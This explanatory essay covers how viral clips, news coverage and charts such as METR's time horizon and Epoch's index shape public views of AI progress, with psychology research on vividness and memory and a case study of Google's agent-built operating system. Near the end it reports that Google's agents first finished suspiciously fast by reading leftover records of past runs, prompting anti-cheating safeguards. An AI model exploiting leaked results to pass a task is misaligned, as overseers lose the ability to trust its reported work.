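# How vivid demonstrations and incidents shape public understanding of AI progress

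## How AI progress is measured and how the public hears of it

Public understanding of AI progress is what people outside the field believe about how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and why. Researchers study these questions by giving successive systems comparable tasks and plotting the results over time. Most other people hear of AI progress through separate events, such as a product launch, a clip that spreads on social media, or a test in which a system does something its makers did not intend.

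In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the company Anthropic, reached people through both a TikTok video and a chart of measured progress. The video was captioned "EXPERTS WARN OF DANGER IF ANTHROPIC'S NEW MODEL GETS INTO THE WRONG HANDS!" and included Ultron, the murderous robot from the Marvel films. *Memes > Doom*, a study of AI videos by the newsletter Free Systems, cites it as an example of how the story of a model too dangerous to release went viral. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, added the same model to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May 2026. The page charts how long a task the best AI systems can complete, and Mythos Preview appears as a point at the end of a rising line.

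People who watch the video learn that somebody thinks one system can do something alarming, but they can't tell whether Mythos was a leap or just the next step. The chart shows roughly how the model compares with those of a year earlier, though not what it would do in the wrong hands.

The chart shows a *capability trend*, which is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do, measured on comparable tasks. A trend has a *level* (what systems can do now) and a *slope* (how fast that is changing). A *demonstration* is a chosen performance shown to an audience as evidence of what a system can do. An *incident* is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its authorization. A single demonstration or incident provides evidence about the level, for one kind of task at one date. Estimating the slope requires at least two comparable observations,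 and explaining it requires much more evidence. People can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. Someone who thinks today's systems are weak but improving fast will expect more change over the next year than someone who thinks they are highly capable but no longer improving.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Once systems solve nearly all of them, the benchmark no longer distinguishes a good system from a better one. A score on an old benchmark also does little to predict a score on a new one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its measure, gives these problems as the reason for wanting a common scale, for which METR chose human working time. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the system will succeed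 half the time.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to fall back on estimates. An AI agent (a model plus software that gives it tools) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

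where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter.

METR's January 2026 table listed a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is about 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every three and a half to four months. The Opus 4.5 figure is probably somewhat high, because in March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had, so this estimate is only a lower bound and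 cannot show how fast the horizon grew after Opus 4.5.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The horizon also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, who are closer to freelancers than to colleagues who know the code.

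METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong by ErnestScribbler (2026), examined METR's practice of treating the human time for each task as exactly known, when it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that "the best systems handle 16-hour tasks" is therefore much less certain than the claim that "the length of task has been doubling every few months". The doubling time could still change if METR's stronger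 testers did the harder tasks, but checking that requires data from METR.

Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, a steady doubling time across the whole period conceals some acceleration in what the systems can do.

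METR's newest measurements date from 20 November 2026, and the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, summarizes them fairly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

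### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Unlike a minute, a point has no meaning outside the scale, but the index covers far more kinds of task than METR's suite.

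Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also split the data at April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, so the recent rate is similar with either date. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is weak evidence of a further speed-up, because OpenAI calculated the figure itself and over a different period.

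A new record on the index can mean little. The top score rose five times between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last of these records with 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes GPT-5.5 Pro's score, so it is unclear which model was better. The rise of about 26 points since September 2024 is far larger than the margin of error.

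A high test score may not show how well a model does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave tasks from its own office to six models, including the two at the top of its index, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside the companies to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours. Naam adds that the gap is widening, so the charts would also mislead readers about how fast AI is improving.

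His claim about the level is well supported. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. His claim about the slope is more open to doubt. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by the autumn, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. These gains are too large to call stagnation. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate at a given length understates the gain.

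### Why the pace changed

The causes of AI progress are harder to see than its level or rate. Epoch notes that the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but the timing alone doesn't show that either caused it.

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this was not due to faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty,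 to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Naam argues that the acceleration partly reflects Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks only the scores of unreleased models rule that reading out. Outsiders can judge a product's ability by using it and follow the rate of progress on a public chart, but they have to take somebody's word on whether that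 rate has increased.

### What reaches the public

Very little of this material is in what people scroll past. Free Systems collected roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with over two billion views between them, by searching for keywords that suggest a positive or negative view of AI. Language models then sorted the transcripts, with hand-checked samples to set the thresholds. Videos by "adopters", who use or show off AI, outnumbered those by "resisters" about three to one. Weighted by views, the topics were these:

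| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Threat to human existence | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

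None of the twelve topics is the pace of improvement. Viewers may still get a sense of it, since this year's dancing pandas look better than last year's, and one video in the deepfake group is titled "A.I. Content Is Getting Too Good." But the clips mostly show AI making pictures, video and music, while METR tests software work. People who watch the clips and people who watch the chart could disagree about the pace and both be right, because they are following different abilities.

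The three-to-one ratio deserves less weight than the list of topics. It depends on the choice of keywords, and only opinion polls measure what viewers think. A panda video counts as adoption whether or not its maker has any opinion about AI. A commenter under the article pointed out that views are not endorsement, since a clip with two million views and a thread full of complaints about "AI slop" counts as positive.

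The best recent study of newspaper coverage, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The *Journal* was the most favourable and the *Post* the most critical. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The most frequent criticism, found in over half the articles, was that the technology did not work well enough.

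Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 71% leaned towards benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such person. Most articles (90%) focused on the present. Although 41% compared it with the future at least once, mostly hopefully, their main subject was what a product could do at the time, so readers learned more about current abilities than about the pace of improvement.

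It is doubtful that this still holds. Coverage of AI in these papers dipped in 2021–22 and surged in 2023. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) complain that the media have widely publicized AI companies' displays of hacking skill and mathematical discovery that looked weaker once experts examined them. Both are long-standing critics of the industry, and they don't support their judgment with a count of articles, but it concerns the press of 2026.

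When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) led with the company's own comparison, in which Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. The article adds that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113. The only measure of progress over time it gives is Astra's 5.2-point lead over its predecessor, so readers can't see the longer trend.

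Sometimes a chart of AI progress itself becomes news. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of METR's chart circulating endlessly on X, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. By February 2026 the chart had reached local radio, where Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* told a general audience that the whole tech world seemed to be closely following updates to one graph. It also said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, although METR's chart shows a doubling in task length.

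## Why one vivid case can outweigh a statistic

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people more than dull, abstract information does. If they were right, a TikTok video about one AI model could shape opinion more than a chart comparing many models. Later experiments support only part of this. People remember stories better than statistics, and they generalize from a single case even when told it is unusual. But when people have a story and a statistic in front of them, the statistic often persuades them more.

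### Vividness, availability and base rates

*Vividness* is the quality of being concrete, emotionally engaging and close to the audience. A video of a robot dropping a plate in somebody's kitchen is more vivid than the percentage of plates it drops, but a prospective buyer would learn more from the percentage.

People often confuse vividness with *availability*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

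In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People who tried to write the names down recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names, but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 people said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

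Availability doesn't require vividness. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that occur more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of the 152, 105 thought that most of these letters were more common in first place, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third.

Later researchers tried to separate the ease of recall from the examples themselves by asking people to list either a few examples or many, and then to make a judgment. Somebody who struggles to find a tenth example may conclude that the thing is rare, even after listing nine. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, gathered 142 papers on this effect to examine whether the feeling of ease explains it.

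News coverage may affect which examples come to mind. *Availability*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. People may have made the second mistake because they hear more about murders, but the estimates alone can't confirm this.

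A different mistake, *base-rate neglect*, is judging a particular case by its details alone and ignoring the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole group. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky asked 114 people to predict which of nine subjects a graduate student called Tom W. was studying, based on a short sketch of his personality. A second group of 69 estimated how many students took each subject, and a third group of 65 rated how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. The predictions matched the resemblance ratings almost exactly. Most people thought Tom was probably in computer science, then a small field, because he sounded like a computer scientist.

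People can neglect a base rate even when they know it, so the problem isn't only recall but also how the information is presented. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a diagram with six rows, each containing five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that pass through one symbol in each row. Most of them (54) wrongly thought that more paths contained six Xs than five Xs and one O. They then gave 82 other people the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck where five-sixths of the cards are marked X. Of this second group, 71 correctly thought that five Xs and one O would be more frequent than six Xs.

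The diagram shows individual paths, and it is easy to trace one made entirely of Xs. The card problem states the proportion of Xs instead. Tversky and Kahneman think people given the card problem chose five Xs and one O because it looked most like the deck, not because they were better at mathematics. The result is still striking because the two problems are mathematically identical and only the diagram draws attention to single examples.

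### Generalizing from unusual cases

Nisbett and his colleague Eugene Borgida found that people can learn a surprising statistic without applying it to individuals. They told students that few participants in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger in trouble, but the students still expected two pleasant-looking participants to have helped. Other students were told only that these two had not helped, and they immediately and correctly concluded that helping was less common than they had thought.

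The two cases were at least representative. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) tested what happens when people have reason to think a case isn't. According to *Biased sampling*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds, people read a story about a woman on welfare. The researchers told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, others that she was atypical, and the rest neither. They then measured the readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general.

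People who had been warned that the woman was atypical still generalized from her, much as people who thought she was typical did. In a second experiment, viewers watched a filmed interview with a prison guard, who came across as humane to some and callous to others. They again based their opinion of prison guards on the one they had seen, regardless of how typical the researchers had said he was.

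An atypical case can still be informative. The callous guard shows that a prison can employ such a man, which a viewer may not have known. But he is poor evidence of how most guards behave, and the label should have made viewers much more cautious about generalizing from him.

There are at least two possible reasons why it didn't. One is that people were told the woman or the guard was atypical but not what a typical one was like, so they had nothing to put in place of the person they had just met. They may also have lacked the skill to work out what an unbiased sample would have shown, which is harder than knowing that a sample is biased. *Beware of samples!* (2000), a theoretical article on errors of judgment, argues that the examples people meet are usually a biased selection, because some things are nearer or more noticeable than others, and that people don't know how to correct for this.

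Unusual cases also come to mind first. Morewedge (2012) reports four experiments supporting the idea that people predict what somebody will do from that person's least typical past behaviour, because they remember it most readily. A colleague who once lost his temper at a meeting may be known for it years later, even if he was calm at a hundred others.

If people treat AI systems the same way, a caption saying that a clip was the best of fifty attempts will correct viewers' impressions less than its author hopes. A caption that also described the typical attempt might work better, because viewers would have something else to generalize from. Hamill and colleagues did not test this.

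### Stories last longer in memory

A statistic can convince people and still lose its influence by the next day. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) measured this in an online experiment with 985 people. Participants guessed how likely a randomly chosen review of each of three imaginary products was to be positive, with a chance of winning $30 for accuracy. At first they had no reason to expect good or bad reviews, so the sensible guess was 50%.

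Participants then received a statistic about one product, such as that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. About another they received a story, a single review with a few sentences on the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin goes to a restaurant where the fish looks stale, the sushi rolls fall apart and the waiter is rude. They received no information about the third product. They guessed straight away and again a day later.

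| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the guess, straight away | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change remaining a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the kind of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The loss figures come from the published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024). Participants received no new information overnight, so the change between the two guesses must come from memory.

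The first row shows that people responded sensibly to both stories and statistics when they read them, and that statistics had slightly more influence. After reading a story, they moved their guesses by 18.3 points, while a perfect reasoner who counted only the single review would have moved by 18.7. After reading statistics, they moved by 20.6 points, against an ideal of 22.0. Stories had more influence the next day because people had forgotten the statistics.

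Graeber and colleagues explain this by *interference*, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. A question about the restaurant is a cue that people use to search for matching memories. "4 out of 13 were positive" is easy to confuse with a similar figure for a bicycle or a video game, but Justin's stale fish is easier to recall because people associate it only with the restaurant.

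Several further experiments fit this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, which gave people more to confuse. The influence of stories faded more when they resembled each other. When the researchers gave people a statistic and asked them to imagine a typical review to go with it, the statistic's initial influence was no greater, but more of that influence remained the next day. The imagined details helped people recall the number.

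When people forgot a statistic, they usually forgot all of it. Graeber and colleagues estimate that people failed to recall the information in 73% of cases with a statistic and 39% of cases with a story. Among people who remembered what kind of information they had received and which way it pointed, there was practically no difference between statistics and stories.

Emotion seems to have played a smaller part than one might expect. People correctly recalled 61% of stories whose details were all good or all bad, 55% of mixed stories and 49% of neutral ones. They recalled even neutral stories far better than statistics. This suggests that people remember a case mainly because it is distinctive, though a neutral story also has concrete details that make it fairly vivid.

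A person who follows AI news probably has the same difficulty as the participants with six products. Several companies release models in a typical month, and each announcement includes percentage scores on tests with similar names. A story about an AI system that broke out of a test competes with fewer similar memories. But Graeber and colleagues note in a 2023 column, also called *Stories, statistics, and memory*, that stories lose this advantage when people encounter many similar ones. By that reasoning, each new video of a dancing robot should be less memorable than the last.

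The experiment lasted one day and excluded people who said they had written the information down. An AI researcher who looks at METR's chart every week doesn't have to remember it. The memory gap matters most for people who see a figure once and form an opinion about it much later, as most of the public probably does.

### When statistics persuade better

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness and found little support for Nisbett and Ross's original claim that vivid information is more persuasive. Vivid messages were often easier to remember, but people who remember a message don't necessarily agree with it.

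Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often doesn't affect people's attitudes but added that it can help or harm a message. They proposed that the effect depends on which thoughts the message brings to mind. On this view, a striking advertisement that reminds viewers of what they dislike about the product will do worse than a dull one. A frightening video about an AI model could likewise remind some viewers how often they have seen such warnings before.

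Researchers still disagree about how much of the vividness effect holds up. The paper *beyond the obvious* lists several experiments in which vivid information disproportionately influenced decisions. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined the results of many studies and found that the effect varied with how well people remembered the message, how much they thought about it, and whether the topic was pleasant or unpleasant, so it is hard to predict whether any particular vivid message will persuade.

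In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues combined studies that directly compared statistics with stories in health campaigns. Statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. A smoker might therefore learn the risk of cancer from a number and decide to quit because of a story about a patient.

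Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics were more persuasive depended on how emotionally involved people were. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, the subject was health, or the matter affected the person making the judgment. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the subject was not health, or the matter affected other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, a university news release about the research, says that people rely more on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable.

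Other meta-analyses comparing stories with statistics range from no overall difference to a modest advantage for stories. Some of the figures people cite in favour of stories don't come from such comparisons. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, across 37 samples with 7,376 people. This correlation, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in beliefs, is good evidence that stories persuade to some degree, but not that they persuade better than statistics.

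These results fit Graeber's experiment, where statistics were also slightly ahead until people had a day to forget them. Statistics tend to be most influential when people are deciding what to believe, the subject feels remote and they answer immediately. Stories become more influential when people feel threatened, are deciding what to do, or have to rely on memory. A government that wants people to know a number should tell them shortly before they need it.

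None of these experiments tested judgments about AI. Graeber and colleagues used product reviews, Hamill and colleagues used a welfare recipient and a prison guard, and many of the persuasion studies used health messages. The nearest subject is probably climate change, which is also a gradual trend that most people notice through separate events. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about the environment increased both perceived risk and willingness to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics influenced attitudes only under some conditions, and their effect was stronger when they concerned the audience's own area.

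Applying this to AI requires some guesswork. How quickly models improve is a factual question that probably feels remote to most people, so a chart should be able to persuade them. A report that an AI system has attacked a hospital would be frightening and personal, so that single case would probably outweigh statistics. The same person could therefore accept a statistic about the pace of AI progress and ignore one about the dangers of AI.

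A vivid case could also outweigh a statistic simply because people may never see the statistic. In these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw it, but the videos that Free Systems collected were mostly about things other than the pace of AI progress.

### Why growth is hard to judge

People may misjudge growth even when they see the numbers, because they tend to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication. Psychologists call this tendency *exponential growth bias* when the quantity grows by the same proportion in each period.

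In an early demonstration of the problem, Tversky and Kahneman wrote 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 on a blackboard and gave 87 pupils at Israeli high schools five seconds to estimate the answer. The median estimate was 2,250. Another 114 pupils saw the same numbers in the opposite order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and their median estimate was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

Tversky and Kahneman think the pupils multiplied the first few numbers and estimated the full product from there. A pupil who begins with 8 × 7 × 6 is already above 300, while one who begins with 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 has reached only 24. Both stop too early to see how quickly the product grows. The pupils had all the numbers they needed, so missing information can't explain the error.

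The same thing happened when Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The typical estimate was too low for almost every size. Tversky and Kahneman gave the same explanation, that people can't judge well how fast such quantities grow from what they see at a glance.

The experiment shows that people's first impressions of growth are poor, but they had only five seconds, and this product grows faster than an exponential because the multiplier keeps rising. They might not make the same mistake with a calculator, or when reading a chart of AI progress.

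A simple example shows how large the error can become. Suppose that an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After *t* months it is

$$h(t) = 2^{t/4} \text{ hours.}$$

Suppose somebody sees the system improve from one hour to two in the first four months and expects it to gain another hour every four months after that.

| Time from the start | Doubling every four months | Adding an hour every four months |
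|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours |

The two forecasts are still close after eight months, but after three years the straight-line forecast is about a working day and the other is nearly thirteen 40-hour weeks. The straight-line forecaster was right about what the system could do at the start and four months later, but wrongly assumed that it would keep improving by a constant amount rather than a constant proportion.

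Predicting a quantity that keeps doubling requires knowing how often it doubles, and a single viral clip can't show that. A length of one hour would grow to 64 hours in two years if it doubled every four months, but to only about 11 hours if it doubled every seven.

The example assumes that the doubling continues, but nobody can guarantee that for AI. Unlike the multiplication on the blackboard, a forecast of AI progress has no correct answer until the forecast date. If progress slowed sharply, the person who drew a straight line could be closer to the truth than the person who calculated the doubling correctly.

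If people remember a story for longer than a statistic, they may still rely on it after AI has improved and the story is out of date. In the example, someone whose impression of AI comes from an accurate demonstration a year ago is now wrong by a factor of eight. Similarly, someone who remembers a chatbot making a ridiculous mistake may still expect that mistake long after newer systems have stopped making it. Vivid cases can therefore make people underestimate AI as well as overestimate it.

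Tversky and Kahneman quote a similar observation about floods. In a 1962 study of people who managed land on flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates found that they seemed to worry only about floods no larger than those they had recently experienced. They remembered those floods well and found it hard to imagine a larger one.

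## What a demonstration shows about a system

A company chooses what to put in a demonstration and usually knows beforehand how it will turn out. What the audience can learn about the system depends on how the company made that choice.

### Experiments and displays of virtuosity

In 1988, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is uncertain, from a *display of virtuosity*, which the performers have rehearsed until they are confident it will work. An audience may not be able to tell which it is watching.

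*Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) describes a British case from 1984, when the public was uneasy about the Central Electricity Generating Board carrying spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks. The Board therefore had a diesel train hit a flask head-on at a hundred miles per hour, and millions watched on television. The Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras afterwards that people who weren't convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything".

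The crash was good evidence that a flask could survive one violent collision arranged by the flask's owner. Marshall claimed it showed that the flasks were safe, which is a much broader claim because it also covers fires, other kinds of collision and badly closed flasks.

Rehearsing demonstrations in private and then performing them in public is much older than the computer industry. Experimenters in seventeenth-century London distinguished "trying" an experiment, which meant getting it to work, from "showing" it to others afterwards. Robert Hooke tried his experiments at home. When the Italian Lorenzo Magalotti visited the Royal Society in 1668, he noticed that the experimenters set up their apparatus on a table in the corner and moved it to the middle of the room once it worked.

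AI launches fit Collins's distinction only partly. A launch video is a display, since the company can keep filming until it is satisfied. But the company often releases the product soon afterwards, and millions of people can then try things that nobody rehearsed. These users are running something like an experiment, though most of the results go unrecorded. *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's launches as "strategic spectacles" that let the public play with a new technology but give people no say in how the company develops it.

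People's impressions of AI systems may also change with use. McKelvey and colleagues quote a 2023 talk in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called these systems "impressive but not robust". He said the first demonstration impresses people, but they see the weaknesses after a hundred uses.

A run can be an experiment for engineers who don't know whether their system can do a task. If the company publishes only the run that succeeded, the public sees that same run as a display.

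### Selection among attempts

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so anyone making a demonstration can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that it fails 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Someone who films 60 attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of recording at least one success.

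| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Showing only the best of many attempts can remove nearly all the information a clip gives about a system's reliability. Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 5% of the time. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the viewer should now be about 95% sure that the system is good, because a good system was 18 times as likely to succeed. If the same clip were instead the best of 60 attempts, the viewer should be only 51% sure, because either system would almost certainly succeed at least once.

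Real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are beyond a system no matter how many times it tries. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others, which suggests that this is common. People may also improve the instructions between attempts, which makes a late success more likely than the formula implies.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60 attempts, so a critic who wants a clip of a ridiculous mistake can get one from a very good system. The arithmetic also supports Altman's remark. A new user of such a system will probably be impressed at the first attempt, but has only about a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred attempts without a failure.

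Demonstrating only a system's successes does no harm when users can also pick out the successes. A system that finds a correct proof once in 60 attempts may be useful to a mathematician whose proof-checking software can discard the other 59. The same success rate would be useless for making bank transfers. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying until he gets into a computer network.

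### Google's operating system

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of AI agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, "from a single prompt". The agents wrote the kernel, or core, the file storage, and the drivers for the screen and keyboard. The system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1990s shooting game Doom.

The 93 agents worked inside Google's programming tool, Antigravity 2.0, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model Google released the same day. They called the model 15,314 times and processed over 2.6 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices Google charges customers, that came to $916.92.

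Google was fairly open about the product's faults. It called the system "barebones" and listed missing features such as hardware acceleration and sandboxing, which keeps programs from interfering with each other. It also said the code was not as good as an experienced developer's.

The main criticism came three days later in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call the "single prompt" claim misleading. They point out that Google's post later says the prompts came to "many thousands of lines", and they take this to be the length of the single prompt. In Google's text, "many thousands of lines" describes the instructions for organizing the agents, so there may well have been one short request on top of very long standing instructions. But readers will probably take "single prompt" to mean that somebody typed a few sentences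 into a chat window, which is a poor description of what Google did.

The standing orders are part of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Google's harness gave each agent a role. An Orchestrator divided the work, Workers wrote the code, Reviewers and Critics looked for faults in it, and an Auditor checked for cheating. The harness also restarted agents that got stuck.

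Rabanser and colleagues ask whether Google had tuned this harness for building an operating system, in which case it might do much worse on other tasks. There is some evidence against that. Google says its agents also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a small version of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games. Google also offered the same harness to customers who pay $200 a month, and they can test how well it does on other projects.

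It is much less clear how many attempts Google made. Its post says that the final run had no human guidance or corrections, but Rabanser and colleagues note that it doesn't say whether anyone restarted or approved anything, or how many tries the agents needed. The post does say that the first time the agents produced a complete operating system, they did so suspiciously fast, and the team discovered that the agents had been reading the records of past runs, which it had forgotten to delete. The team then added safeguards against cheating and started again, so the published run was at least the third.

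Failed runs also raise the price of each success. If only one run in 20 had succeeded, each success would have cost about $18,300 on average, not counting the pay of the engineers who built the harness. Nothing in Google's account suggests that so many runs failed, but it doesn't rule that out.

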